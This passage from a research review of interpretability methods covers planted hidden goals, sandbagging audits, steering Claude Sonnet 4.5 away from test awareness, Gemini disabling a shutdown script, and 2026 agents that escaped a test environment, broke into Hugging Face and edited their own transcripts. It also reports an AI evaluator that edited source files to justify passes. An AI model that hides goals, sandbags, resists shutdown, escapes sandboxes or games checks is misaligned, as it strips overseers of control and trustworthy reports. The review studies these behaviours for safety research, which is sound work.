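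A claim such as "models of this family develop a previous token head early in training" therefore has a good chance of holding elsewhere, while "head 11 in layer 4 does it" describes one model. Trott studied a very simple kind of head in closely related models and measured only attention, so this is close to the best case. The result doesn't show that a 26-head circuit, or an explanation of how its parts work together, would carry over.

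### What a high score rewards

In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023), Hsia and colleagues showed that scores can easily rise without the explanations getting better. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. The paper covers explanations that highlight the words behind a text classifier's decision. These explanations score well on one common measure if deleting the highlighted words makes the classifier much less confident, and on another if keeping only those words leaves it about as confident as before.

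Hsia and colleagues raised both scores sharply without improving the explanations. The classifier's predictions and the highlighted words on normal text stayed the same. Their trick works because text with missing words looks unusual, so a classifier can detect the deletions and respond with whatever confidence raises the score, while treating complete sentences as before.

Entrants to MIB can't use this trick, since they don't control the language models. They can still choose a circuit or a map that does well under the benchmark's interventions for reasons unrelated to how the model normally works. They can also get a top score in the circuit track without explaining what any component does. Mueller and colleagues call a benchmark "a claim as to what should be considered important", and on that view MIB treats finding the right parts as important but doesn't cover explaining them. A place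 on its leaderboard is a publishable artifact in the sense used here.

Benchmarks have so far been better at exposing weak claims than at confirming understanding. AxBench showed in a single well-run comparison that autoencoders were not a competitive way to control a model, despite the memorable Golden Gate Bridge demonstration. Confirming understanding requires testing whether an explanation predicts something its makers could not tune for, such as the response to a new photograph or the identity of a planted trigger. These tests need human participants or specially prepared models, so they are slower and more expensive than computing a faithfulness score, and researchers run them less often.

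### The four questions

Developers cited higher scores on measures such as reconstruction as evidence that their methods were improving. SAEBench claimed that a wider set of measures would give a better picture of the methods. The set as a whole did, although two measures that the paper introduced did not.

Conclusions changed when researchers compared methods with simple alternatives, such as prompts or photographs, and when they tested benchmarks on cases with known answers, such as a perfect autoencoder. Prompts and photographs were available from the start. Artificial activations with known features also existed before SAEBench, though Chanin used a newer and more realistic version.

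Borowski and colleagues published their comparison about three years after the artificial images became popular. AxBench, from Stanford University and the research group Pr(AI)²R, appeared 15 months after Anthropic's first paper on sparse autoencoders. Chanin helped write SAEBench and published his audit of it 14 months later. The three-year delay fits the incentives explanation, but that explanation doesn't account for why Chanin willingly discredited measures from his own paper.

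DAS is still the strongest of MIB's original methods for locating variables, and probing across many datasets is still a fairly reliable way to compare autoencoders. Prompting remains the strongest baseline for steering. Low scores on known circuits can rule methods out, but no benchmark yet shows that a high-scoring method explains a large language model correctly.

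## Finding hidden goals and suppressing test awareness

Casper and his colleagues planted triggers in an image classifier and asked people to find them. Researchers have since done much the same with language models, planting a goal or a habit and then training the model to deny it. This is closer to what AI developers want from interpretability, since a model's answers may not reveal a bad goal. It is also harder to pass off a persuasive but wrong explanation, because the organisers know the right answer.

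### A blind audit

In 2025, Sam Marks and colleagues gave a language model a hidden objective based on reward hacking, which means earning high scores in training without doing what the developers wanted. They also trained it to conceal this objective when questioned. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what it was hiding. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found the objective.

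Some of the methods needed only the model's output. A chat model normally writes the assistant's side of a conversation, and researchers train it to keep the secret in that role. Marks and colleagues introduced user persona sampling, in which the model instead writes the user's next message, which can contain things the assistant would withhold. Sparse autoencoders, which are used to examine the model's internals, also helped. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from a Google DeepMind team, counts extracting a hidden goal among the successes of sparse autoencoders.

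The same team points out that the game's organisers supplied a dataset with a few obviously suspicious training documents, so some solutions amounted to "a fancy semantic search". This makes it hard to know how much the internal tools helped. A company auditing its own model would also have the training data, but if the model had picked up a bad goal by accident, that data would probably contain no documents describing it.

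Four teams are also too few to compare methods, and a team that has learned the answer can't play again. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a game with similar limits. Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test of ability. A single team examined ten models and could not identify the sandbaggers from their outputs alone. Autoencoders and probes showed promise, but the researchers tried them only after the game, when they knew which models were sandbagging and could keep adjusting the tools until they worked.

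### Fifty-six models with something to hide

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which can start again without remembering the answer. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, and another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions.

The researchers planted each of the 14 behaviours in two ways, using either example conversations or documents describing the behaviour. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess, one of which worked better than the other. This produced 56 models (14 × 2 × 2).

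The agent, built on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour. The agent made 16 attempts with each combination of model and tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| None | 35.5% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |
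| Making the model begin its answer with chosen words, using many varied prompts | 51.6% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, using many varied prompts | 53.2% |
| Having the model continue plain text, using many varied prompts | 58.0% |

The last three tools need no access to the model's internals. A second language model wrote the varied prompts, and without it the three tools did no better than ordinary chat.

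Five tools used the model's internals: two kinds of steering vector, autoencoder features, a method that converts a middle layer's activations into words, and "activation oracles", language models trained to describe activations. These tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained with documents and the weaker protection against confessing. They made almost no difference on models trained with conversations and the same protection. With the stronger protection, they lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

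An autoencoder did help with one model that was skeptical of AI regulation. The agent found this bias in only 1 of 16 attempts with ordinary chat, but in 8 with the autoencoder, whose features related to AI governance prompted it to ask about specific policies. But it succeeded in 14 attempts with activation oracles, and in 15 with each of two of the tools that used varied prompts. None of the internal tools helped with the model that flattered Anthropic researchers. The agent got the clue it needed when that model wrote the user's messages and invented users who said they worked at Anthropic.

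Internal tools can find some hidden behaviours, but on average they did worse than good questioning, partly because the agent used their results poorly. One model cheated on programming tasks by writing answers for the specific tests. The autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. The agent, Haiku 4.5, is a small model, and a more capable investigator might make better use of the same features.

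Planted behaviours may also make internal tools look better than they are. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model's representations, while a behaviour that emerged in ordinary training might be more spread out. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also questions whether success on planted behaviours carries over to natural ones. It measures a tool by how much better an AI agent predicts a model's behaviour with the tool than without it, which is very close to the definition of understanding used here.

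### A score of zero

The best-known practical use of a model's internals in an audit involved Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) summarises the results from the model's system card, the developer's report on its abilities and risks. Anthropic tested the model on 100 scenarios designed to tempt it into harmful actions. It took the harmful action in none of them, while its predecessor did so about 11% of the time. But in more than 80% of the scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 said it suspected a test.

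Anthropic's researchers wanted to know what the model would do without this suspicion. They looked for directions in its activations that might represent it, and steered the model away from them. Some of these directions came from very simple contrasts, such as one between a sentence announcing a fictional scenario and the same sentence announcing a real one. The standard recipe for such a vector is

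$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[a(x_i^{\text{test}}) - a(x_i^{\text{real}})\right], \qquad a' = a - \alpha v$$

Here $a(x)$ is the model's activation on prompt $x$, $n$ is the number of pairs of prompts, and $\alpha$ sets the steering strength. The two prompts in a pair are nearly identical, so most of what they share cancels out, and the remainder should mainly reflect the difference between fiction and reality.

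Steering made the model mention tests less often, and with some steering directions the harmful actions returned. Their rate stayed between 0% and 5% in most settings and reached 8–9% at most.

The DeepMind team concludes that Sonnet 4.5 had been choosing the most ethical action in order to pass, and that its true rate of misalignment was about 8%. These conclusions go further than the evidence. According to Henry, Anthropic's researchers think that recognising a test mostly reminded the model of its principles. The 8% is also the top of a range, and picking the highest of several noisy results tends to exaggerate an effect. The original rate of zero is uncertain too, because if each scenario were an independent trial, a model with a true rate of 3% would get through 100 of them without a harmful action about one time in twenty.

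Still, the experiment changed an important conclusion. The test alone showed a fall from 11% to zero, which suggested that Anthropic had eliminated the problem. With steering, the worst results were close to the predecessor's, so the improvement might have been much smaller.

### Why a simple contrast was enough

The DeepMind team reported that autoencoder features did no better than the simple contrasts in this work, although it had expected them to make steering against an abstract concept easier. The likely reason is that simpler methods are usually enough when researchers already know which concept they want, which is also how Peng and colleagues explained the weak results of autoencoder probes. Nothing in an autoencoder's training requires any single feature to separate tests from real situations.

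A feature's description can also be a poor guide to what the feature does. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, describe two features that both respond to the colour green and promote green-related words. When asked the colour of grass, the model answered "Green". Suppressing one feature changed the answer to "Red", but suppressing the other had no effect.

They explained the difference by examining which later features each one influenced. The feature that changed the answer was connected to naming colours, including a feature for saying the word "green". The other was connected to the numerical codes that web designers use for colours. They therefore tried a new prompt that asked for green's code. Suppressing the second feature now changed the answer from 00FF00, the code for green, to 0000FF, the code for blue, as the explanation had predicted.

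They then gave Claude Opus 4.7 ten groups of three to five similar features and asked it to rank the features in each group by how likely each was to change an answer. A score of 0 means the right feature always came first, and random ordering would average 0.5. Using the passages that most activated each feature, Opus scored 0.457, hardly better than guessing. Adding the words that each feature promotes and the later features it influences improved the score to 0.355. Ten groups is a small sample, and Anthropic presents the work as preliminary, but the result suggests that choosing a steering feature by its label is unreliable.

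Goel and colleagues also used the method in a safety test where an AI assistant about to be shut down has the chance to blackmail the person responsible. Claude Haiku 4.5 normally recognises the test and refuses. Of several features related to desperation, only one was connected to features for acting on it, and the rest to features for discussing it. Strengthening that one feature made Haiku resort to blackmail, but strengthening the others did not. The connections had therefore picked out the right feature, although strengthening it artificially can't show that it would cause blackmail in normal use.

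### Ruling out side effects

Adding or subtracting a direction can damage a model, so Sonnet 4.5's harmful actions could have returned because steering confused it rather than because it was less aware of being tested. To check this, Anthropic's researchers also steered it along random directions. This neither reduced its mentions of tests nor brought back the harmful actions, so general disruption is an unlikely explanation.

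The DeepMind team notes that the supposed test-awareness vector might also contain something related to misalignment. Steering with it would then cause the bad behaviour directly, even if Sonnet 4.5 would never misbehave in real use. Random directions can't rule this out, because a random direction is very unlikely to contain any particular concept and so would look harmless either way. The team doesn't believe this happened, but considers it important to check.

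*AuditBench* gives a good reason to take it seriously. When Sheshadri and colleagues steered their models with an "honesty" vector, the models often confessed to kinds of misalignment they did not have. The agent then wasted time on false leads, which helps explain why honesty steering did so much worse than ordinary chat.

Two further checks would help. Researchers could apply the same vector during ordinary tasks, where the model shows no sign of suspecting a test. If harmful actions became more common there too, the vector would be causing them by itself. They could also steer a model organism trained to behave differently during tests and in normal use. Since they would already know its normal behaviour, they could see whether steering produces that behaviour or something else. Both checks require access to the model's activations, so only Anthropic, or someone it gives access to, can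 run them on Sonnet 4.5.

### DeepMind's proxy tasks

The DeepMind team opens its case for changing strategy with the Sonnet 4.5 result. In December 2025, the team announced that it had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. It would instead work on problems that seemed important for making advanced AI safe, and judge its progress by proxy tasks. For example, researchers who want to catch a future model plotting against its developers can't study that model yet, but they can try to find a hidden goal in a current model.

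The team proposes testing a proxy task by asking whether success on it would make the researchers believe they were closer to the real goal. The team learned from its own work that better reconstruction by an autoencoder fails this test. A proxy task can also be a prediction about what an intervention will do, so the approach allows research that aims to explain something.

The team's study of shutdown resistance shows that the method may matter little. In one experiment, a model solved maths problems on a computer that would shut down before the model had finished, and the model could disable the shutdown script. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes did so. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused by conflicting instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, rather than trying to survive. When the researchers told it that the shutdown took priority, it always complied. They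 had formed an explanation, predicted the effect of a change and confirmed it without examining the model's activations.

That result fits this report's definition of understanding better than many circuit diagrams do, but it does not explain how the model weighs conflicting instructions. Other researchers found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted shutdown even after the clarification.

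### Anthropic's change of direction

Anthropic's interpretability team followed a year later. Its long-term aim had been to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into readable components and explaining how those components interact. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year the team has turned to research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on detecting misaligned behaviour that a model does not mention in its written reasoning, and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It continues basic research on how models think and generalise.

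This is partly because written reasoning may be becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If this continues, a method that worked for Gemini's shutdown resistance will work less often, and researchers will need internal evidence more.

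Lindsey's other main reason is that models have recently done things that need investigating, including attacking real computer systems and trying to hide forbidden actions. He argues that such investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" at the time. But needing to know this doesn't mean anyone has a tool that can find it out.

One major investigation in 2026 used no evidence from inside the models. In July, AI agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Henry recounts how Redwood Research and METR, an independent evaluator, investigated with about 1,300 transcripts and a message board the agents had used. The agents had looked for ways to edit their own transcripts, and METR found that they had succeeded, on a small scale, in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.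 METR could not question the main model involved. Henry searched the 91-page report for the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic", and found none.

He takes this as an argument for monitoring activations, which agents can't edit as easily as text. The altered transcripts support his argument. But OpenAI concluded that its existing system for monitoring written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach if it had been running, so the simpler tool might have been enough this time.

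Companies are also building internal monitors. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that a clear internal signal accompanies reward hacking and that probes can detect it in real time. Like the company's work for Rakuten, this is a product as well as a research result. Henry cites a 2024 study in which attackers fooled a probe, reducing its recall, the share of bad cases it catches, to zero. They needed access to the probe or control over the model's training, which an ordinary user wouldn't have. Henry agrees with Nanda that a monitor can miss many things and still be worth having, provided it doesn't miss the same things as the other safeguards.

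### Pragmatic or ambitious

Researchers can succeed at proxy tasks for the wrong reasons. The DeepMind team gives the example of a lie detector that recognises only explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now". It could get a perfect score on a benchmark but miss any lie the model planned more subtly. The suspicious documents in the hidden-goal audit are a real case of the same problem.

The team accepts this and recommends that researchers regularly look for flaws in their own tasks, for example by testing the method on different data, and replace a task if success at it stops tracking the real goal. This is good advice, but it only works if researchers are willing to discredit tasks they are doing well on. The critics' argument about incentives applies here too, because a high score on a safety task can make a paper publishable as easily as a diagram can.

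Researchers can also build a useful tool without understanding much. The DeepMind team acknowledges this about the Sonnet 4.5 work, which it classifies as using a model's internals for control and not as interpretability. Anthropic's researchers correctly predicted that suppressing test awareness would bring back some harmful actions, but they didn't explain how the model recognises a test or how this changes what it does. Without such an explanation, nobody could say in advance whether the same vector would fail on the next model.

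The team replies that its aim is safety, and that its successes so far have not required complete understanding. It suspects that networks contain some readable structure that governs the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules that nobody has made much progress on. It is willing to work with the readable part and leave the rest unexplained.

Much of the dispute is about whether this is safe. If dangerous behaviour usually depends on the main structure, as the persona features in emergent misalignment suggest, partial explanations may catch most of it. If it depends on rare combinations of messy rules, as Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument about unusual cases implies, a tool that works on the readable part will miss the behaviour that matters most. The audits can't settle which is true, because the organisers planted behaviours they could describe in a sentence.

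Other critics worry about basic science. One replied to the DeepMind essay by asking readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before developing them. This critic argues that researchers who must show results on a task within weeks will never make discoveries of that kind. The DeepMind team thinks this might be true, and its members disagree about how much undirected research the field needs. The team still expects such research to be overrepresented because many researchers find it the most appealing, but admits that it is hard to tell how many researchers take the ambitious approach.

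Lindsey's group, which did the Sonnet 4.5 work, takes a middle approach. According to the DeepMind essay, it starts with an interesting question, explores freely with whatever tools seem promising, and uses an objective task mainly to check the result at the end. The success of the Sonnet 4.5 work therefore only weakly supports choosing a proxy task at the start, though it does support using one before publication.

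A company's interpretability team may also have its own reasons to prefer work with quick applications. The DeepMind researchers deny that they changed direction to prove themselves useful to Google, and say that they have a lot of freedom. Their published reasons, especially the disappointing results with autoencoders, are enough to explain the change. Even so, if the two best-known industrial teams both favour work that will be useful soon, the ambitious programme will depend more on universities and independent groups, which usually can't examine the most capable models.

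### The four questions

Marks and colleagues claimed that investigators could find a hidden goal in a language model, and three of their four teams did. Anthropic claimed that test awareness contributed to Sonnet 4.5's perfect score, and its steering experiments supported this. The DeepMind team's claim that the model's true misalignment rate was about 8% had less support.

Comparing internal tools with better questioning changed the conclusions about audits. This comparison was possible from the start, but running it at scale required AI agents that could carry out whole investigations. For Sonnet 4.5, the decisive check compared the effects of steering the model away from test awareness with those of steering it in random directions.

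Sheshadri and colleagues, including Marks, published their comparison 11 months after the original audit. Anthropic's researchers checked the Sonnet 4.5 score before publishing it. In both cases insiders checked the work quickly, which fits the incentives explanation poorly. However, both groups were working on problems that their employer needed to solve. This gave them a reason to find out the truth, which someone who discovers a circuit in GPT-2 small may lack.

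Investigators can find many planted goals, most reliably by questioning the model in varied ways. Tools that examine the model's internals are useful when they supply a clue that questioning misses. Steering a model to suppress its awareness of being tested is a good way to show that a test score is misleading, but not a good way to measure how often the model would misbehave in real use.

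## What rerunning the research shows

Most interpretability papers have no known answer to check their findings against, unlike a hidden-goal audit, whose organisers know what the model is hiding. But many papers come with code, so other people can at least check whether it runs and produces the published numbers. Conference reviewers seldom have time to do this. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) used an AI evaluator built on Anthropic's Claude Code to do these checks on 30 interpretability projects.

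### Thirty projects

People wrote only ten of the projects, including ROME, the fact-editing method. An AI agent produced the other 20. Ten were attempts to reproduce known results, such as the indirect object circuit, and ten were studies of open questions, such as how a model recognises sarcasm. A failure in the agent's version of the indirect object study is therefore not evidence against Wang and colleagues' original.

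The evaluator applied up to 23 yes-or-no checks in three areas. Coherence covers whether the plan, code, results and conclusions fit together. Reproducibility covers whether the code works and whether an agent that hasn't seen the report gets the same results from a fresh run. Generalisation covers whether a finding or method carries over to a new model, new data or a similar task, and one successful example is enough to pass.

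| Area | Projects with at least one failure | Most common failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coherence | 80% | No error bars or significance tests |
| Reproducibility | 93.3% | Code that produced errors |
| Generalisation | 10% | A finding that did not carry over to a new model |

These figures make the research look worse than it was. Bai and colleagues ran the evaluator three times and counted a failure if any run reported one. If an evaluator wrongly fails a sound project on a check 10% of the time, at least one of three independent runs will fail it about 27% of the time.

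Many of the reproducibility failures were also software problems. In 73.3% of the projects, some code did not run cleanly, often because of missing packages or mismatched array sizes, and 63.3% failed a check for duplicated code. AI agents often hit an error and fixed it in the next block. More worryingly, two thirds of the projects failed a check on whether the code correctly implemented the intended computation.

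The rerun results differed from the original numbers by more than 5% in 11 of the 30 projects, but they led to a different conclusion in only one.

All 24 projects with a coherence failure failed the check for error bars or significance tests. They include all 20 of the AI agent's projects and four of the ten human ones. Leaving out both is a fault because readers can't tell an effect from noise, but it doesn't make a claim false.

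Some individual failures were more serious. One AI-written report gave a correlation of 0.66 for a circuit that predicts acronyms, while the rerun gave 0.72. The agent had used only the first 20 examples and did not say so. In its indirect object study, the agent wrote that the evidence "strongly supports" its circuit, but the circuit kept −4.2% of the model's performance, which means it scored the wrong name slightly higher than the right one.

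One human project, on removing concepts from language models, had published results for probing and resistance to attacks, but its repository lacked the code for either. Another included a notebook that wouldn't open because of a missing bracket. On average, the human projects passed 78.9% of the checks, only slightly more than the AI agent's roughly 75%. Ten repositories are too few to estimate how common such problems are in the field.

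### Comparing the evaluator with people

Three of the paper's authors applied the same checks by hand, one person per project, and found 87 failures. The evaluator caught 67 of these and reported 51 others that they had missed.

Not all of the 51 extra issues are important. The evaluator and the human judges disagreed most about duplicated code, where they reached the same verdict in only 30–40% of projects. This was largely because the evaluator flagged blocks that the agent had copied to run on new inputs, and the judges didn't. Repetitive code may therefore account for a good share of the 51. The judges rated the evaluator's work above 4.5 out of 5 on average, but their own team had built it.

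Bai and colleagues also tested two restricted versions of the evaluator. Both were the same kind of AI system with less access, though they are sometimes mistaken for human reviewers.

| What the evaluator could do | Agreement on coherence | Agreement on reproducibility | Agreement on generalisation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read and run everything | 89.3% | 80.6% | 81.1% |
| Read the code but not run it | Not tested | 57.2% | 20.0% |
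| Read only the report | 84.7% | 26.4% | 24.4% |

The restricted versions erred by failing too many projects, not by believing a good story. Without running anything, the second version failed 87–90% of projects on each generalisation check, while the full version failed 3–10%. The experiment shows that an AI system can't judge reproducibility well from text alone, but it doesn't show that persuasive writing wins over human reviewers, which the incentives argument depends on.

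### How corrections reach readers

None of the corrections described so far was a formal retraction. Some circuit paper may have been withdrawn at some point, but the revisions that changed researchers' minds came in later papers, forum posts and new versions of preprints. Retraction would seldom have been appropriate, because it is mainly for fraud or errors that make the results unreliable. The experiments on group arithmetic, for example, were sound, but the researchers drew a mistaken conclusion from them.

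The original paper usually carries no warning that later work has revised its claims. Someone who finds it through a search or a citation has to look through the papers that cite it to learn about the revisions. Specialists hear about them from colleagues, but newcomers and people in other fields often don't.

AI research agents may have the same problem. Bai and colleagues suspect that their agent declared strong support for its failed circuit because it remembered the published literature. If so, an agent can repeat a well-known conclusion even when its own experiment contradicts it, and a superseded explanation could gain apparent confirmations from experiments that didn't support it.

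### Teams that repeat experiments

Second Look Research ran a summer fellowship in 2026 to repeat AI safety experiments. Most of the experiments concerned how models behave rather than their circuits. For example, the fellows found that Google's results on monitoring a model's written reasoning still held for GPT-5.5, a much more capable model than the original study tested. They also repeated tests of whether models can use meaningless filler words to do extra hidden reasoning.

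The replication closest to interpretability is Second Look Fellowship's *Internal state control is a general property of LLMs*. In 2025, Lindsey asked Claude models to copy out a sentence while thinking, or not thinking, about an unrelated word. The activations represented the word more strongly when the model was told to think about it than when it was told not to. This could suggest that models have some deliberate control over their internal states.

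The fellows repeated the experiment on 14 open models with 0.3 to 235 billion parameters. To measure how strongly a model represented a word, they asked it to talk about the word, recorded its activations just before it replied, and subtracted the average for other words. They compared the resulting direction with the model's activations during copying. Their baseline was the similarity to completely unrelated words, which is stricter than zero.

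The effect appeared in every model, including the smallest, and didn't clearly grow or shrink with size. The fellows therefore doubt that it involves anything like self-awareness. They suspect the instruction simply marks some words as worth attending to, an explanation Lindsey had also suggested, but they haven't traced the attention heads that would do this. The replication confirmed the original result, but it also made self-awareness a less plausible explanation, because the effect appeared in models where self-awareness seems far-fetched.

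A related result has been harder to reproduce. Lindsey had also added the direction for a concept to a model's activations and asked whether the model noticed an unusual thought. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports no case that met his strict definition of introspection at any strength or layer tested. It also cites a 2026 study in which large open models could detect that something was odd but couldn't identify the concept. Neither result contradicts the finding about Claude, since different models may have different abilities.

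Second Look Research describes rerunning old experiments on new models as "not incentivized, unlikely to turn into a full publication", which helps explain why few people do it. This is direct testimony that researchers get little reward for such checks, although the group is seeking support for doing them. Cost is a smaller obstacle. The group estimates that rerunning a paper it has already replicated would cost between nothing and $5,000, and it plans to try this with one part-time undergraduate. Replicating a paper in the first place is harder, because the code is often incomplete, uses different settings from the paper or isn't public. Writing up the results can take longer than the engineering.

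*Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications*, a plan for a replication team, expects most replications to end with "everything works and we found 0-2 extremely minor issues". It compares searching for bad papers to searching for haunted houses, because people who set out to find one will come back with a convincing story. Replicators can also be tempted by a good story, and a famous result collapsing makes a better story than one mostly holding up.

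A reader of the plan asked for an example of an important safety paper that had gone unquestioned for too long. The reply cited a Redwood Research paper on adversarial training and noted that its authors had publicly admitted that parts of the original write-up were misleading. One example, corrected by the people who wrote it, is weak evidence that many wrong results remain undetected, although examples will be scarce if few people are checking.

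### An audit of causal assumptions

Code can run without errors and still not support the conclusion. Any causal claim depends on assumptions that connect the experiment to the explanation, which statisticians call identification assumptions. For example, to conclude from patching that a model normally uses a component, researchers must assume that the patch didn't work through an otherwise unused pathway. A larger patching effect doesn't rule out such a pathway.

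In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) checked whether papers state the identification assumptions behind their causal claims. One person first assessed 10 papers chosen to cover four kinds of method. Two people then assessed 30, using only abstracts and basic information about each paper. Accounts of the study therefore give its size as either 10 or 30 papers. Neither audit found a paper with a section devoted to these assumptions.

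The zero out of 30, which Lin and Liu treat as their most robust finding, is close to meaningless. The coders read only abstracts, which would hardly ever reveal whether a paper has a section on assumptions, so they were almost bound to find none. The smaller audit is better evidence on this point, though its 10 papers aren't a representative sample. A paper can also discuss its assumptions without giving them a separate section.

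The larger audit is more informative about how abstracts support their causal claims. Under a strict rule for settling disagreements between coders, 19 of the 30 abstracts presented a performance measure, such as faithfulness, as if it established the causal claim. Under a looser rule, 26 did. The problem appeared in all six papers on sparse autoencoders but in only two of seven on activation patching under the strict rule. Lin and Liu think published warnings about misleading patches have made researchers in that area more careful. If they are right, criticism can improve a field's habits even when nobody withdraws a paper. But the groups are small, and the coders often disagreed.

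### Proposed remedies

Lin and Liu want conferences to require any paper that makes a causal claim to say so in the abstract, name the strategy that supports it and list the assumptions. For each core assumption, authors would test it, measure how much a violation would matter or say what evidence would count against it. They would also explain how their conclusions would change if the assumption failed. The proposal responds to the premise that reviewers judge the story because checking the mechanism takes too much work. A reviewer who knows which assumption matters most can ask for one decisive experiment instead of repeating the whole study.

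Lin and Liu acknowledge the risk that authors will paste in standard paragraphs. Authors also can't list a problem nobody has thought of yet. In their own example, Lin and Liu criticise Wang and colleagues for never engaging with a concern that Makelov and colleagues did not raise until a year after the circuit paper first appeared.

Lan and colleagues want reviewing to continue after publication. On their proposed platform, anyone could post a replication, a failed attempt or a small counterexample, and others could extend or dispute it. Experts would turn the lessons into revisable guidelines, such as running every method on a random network. The platform would also record which experiments, assumptions and earlier claims each claim depends on. For example, a reader could see that a paper relies on causal tracing and that later work has cast doubt on using it to choose where to edit.

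The platform is the only proposal that deals directly with the missing warnings on old papers. It only partly addresses the premise that checks earn researchers little credit, because it makes checks easier to find but a hiring committee may still ignore them. Lan and colleagues admit that the platform would need active users, and researchers who get no credit for posting have little reason to use it. They also warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour, so they want guidelines to set minimum standards, not to certify that a study is correct.

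Preregistration, in which researchers publish their analysis plan before seeing the results, makes it harder to try many analyses and report only the most attractive one. Mahale's study of the indirect object circuit shows that preregistration is feasible in this field. It mainly helps readers, who otherwise can't tell how many analyses were discarded before a neat diagram was published. If conferences accepted papers based on their plans, preregistration would also weaken the reward for striking findings, which the other proposals barely affect. But a lot of interpretability research is exploratory, and a plan can't reveal problems that its tests don't cover. A team that had preregistered tests on the original indirect object sentences would still have missed what happens when both names are repeated.

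Review that runs the code makes one kind of checking much faster. Bai and colleagues' human judges needed 3.35 hours on average for each human-written project, while the evaluator took about one. But in early trials, the evaluator tended to avoid giving negative feedback and sometimes edited the source files to justify a pass, despite instructions not to. Stricter prompts and file restrictions reduced the editing. Human judges also caught 20 failures that the evaluator missed, including one in which an agent had presented a figure from a single task as an average over several.

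A deeper limitation is that most of the disputed explanations in the earlier cases would have passed. ROME does change a model's answers, and guided backpropagation does produce neat outlines. These results were reproducible, and the problem was what people concluded from them. Running the code can keep a false number out of the literature, but exposing a wrong explanation of a correct number requires someone to think of the right experiment. In these cases, that meant testing a random network or a rival explanation. The evaluator's generalisation checks come closest to this, but they require only one success, which is a very low bar.

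### The four questions

Bai and colleagues claimed that execution failures and gaps in evidence are common in interpretability research. They showed this for 30 projects, two thirds of which were done by an AI agent. That is not enough to establish the claim for published work.

The type of failure matters most when interpreting these results. Although the failure rate was 93.3%, only one rerun led to a different conclusion.

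Researchers at the University of Chicago and Carnegie Mellon University published the evaluation in February 2026. That was nearly four years after ROME, the best known of the human-written projects, but within about a year of several others. Second Look's fellows repeated Lindsey's experiment the year after he published it. Reviewers rarely check repositories, and the difficulty of the subject can't explain why, because a check takes an afternoon. This and the lack of credit that Second Look describes both fit the incentives explanation.

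Rerunning the same plan and code led to the same conclusions in 29 projects, but this is a limited test. Lindsey's finding about internal states held up in a harder test, on new models and against a stricter baseline, although it now looks less like evidence of self-awareness.
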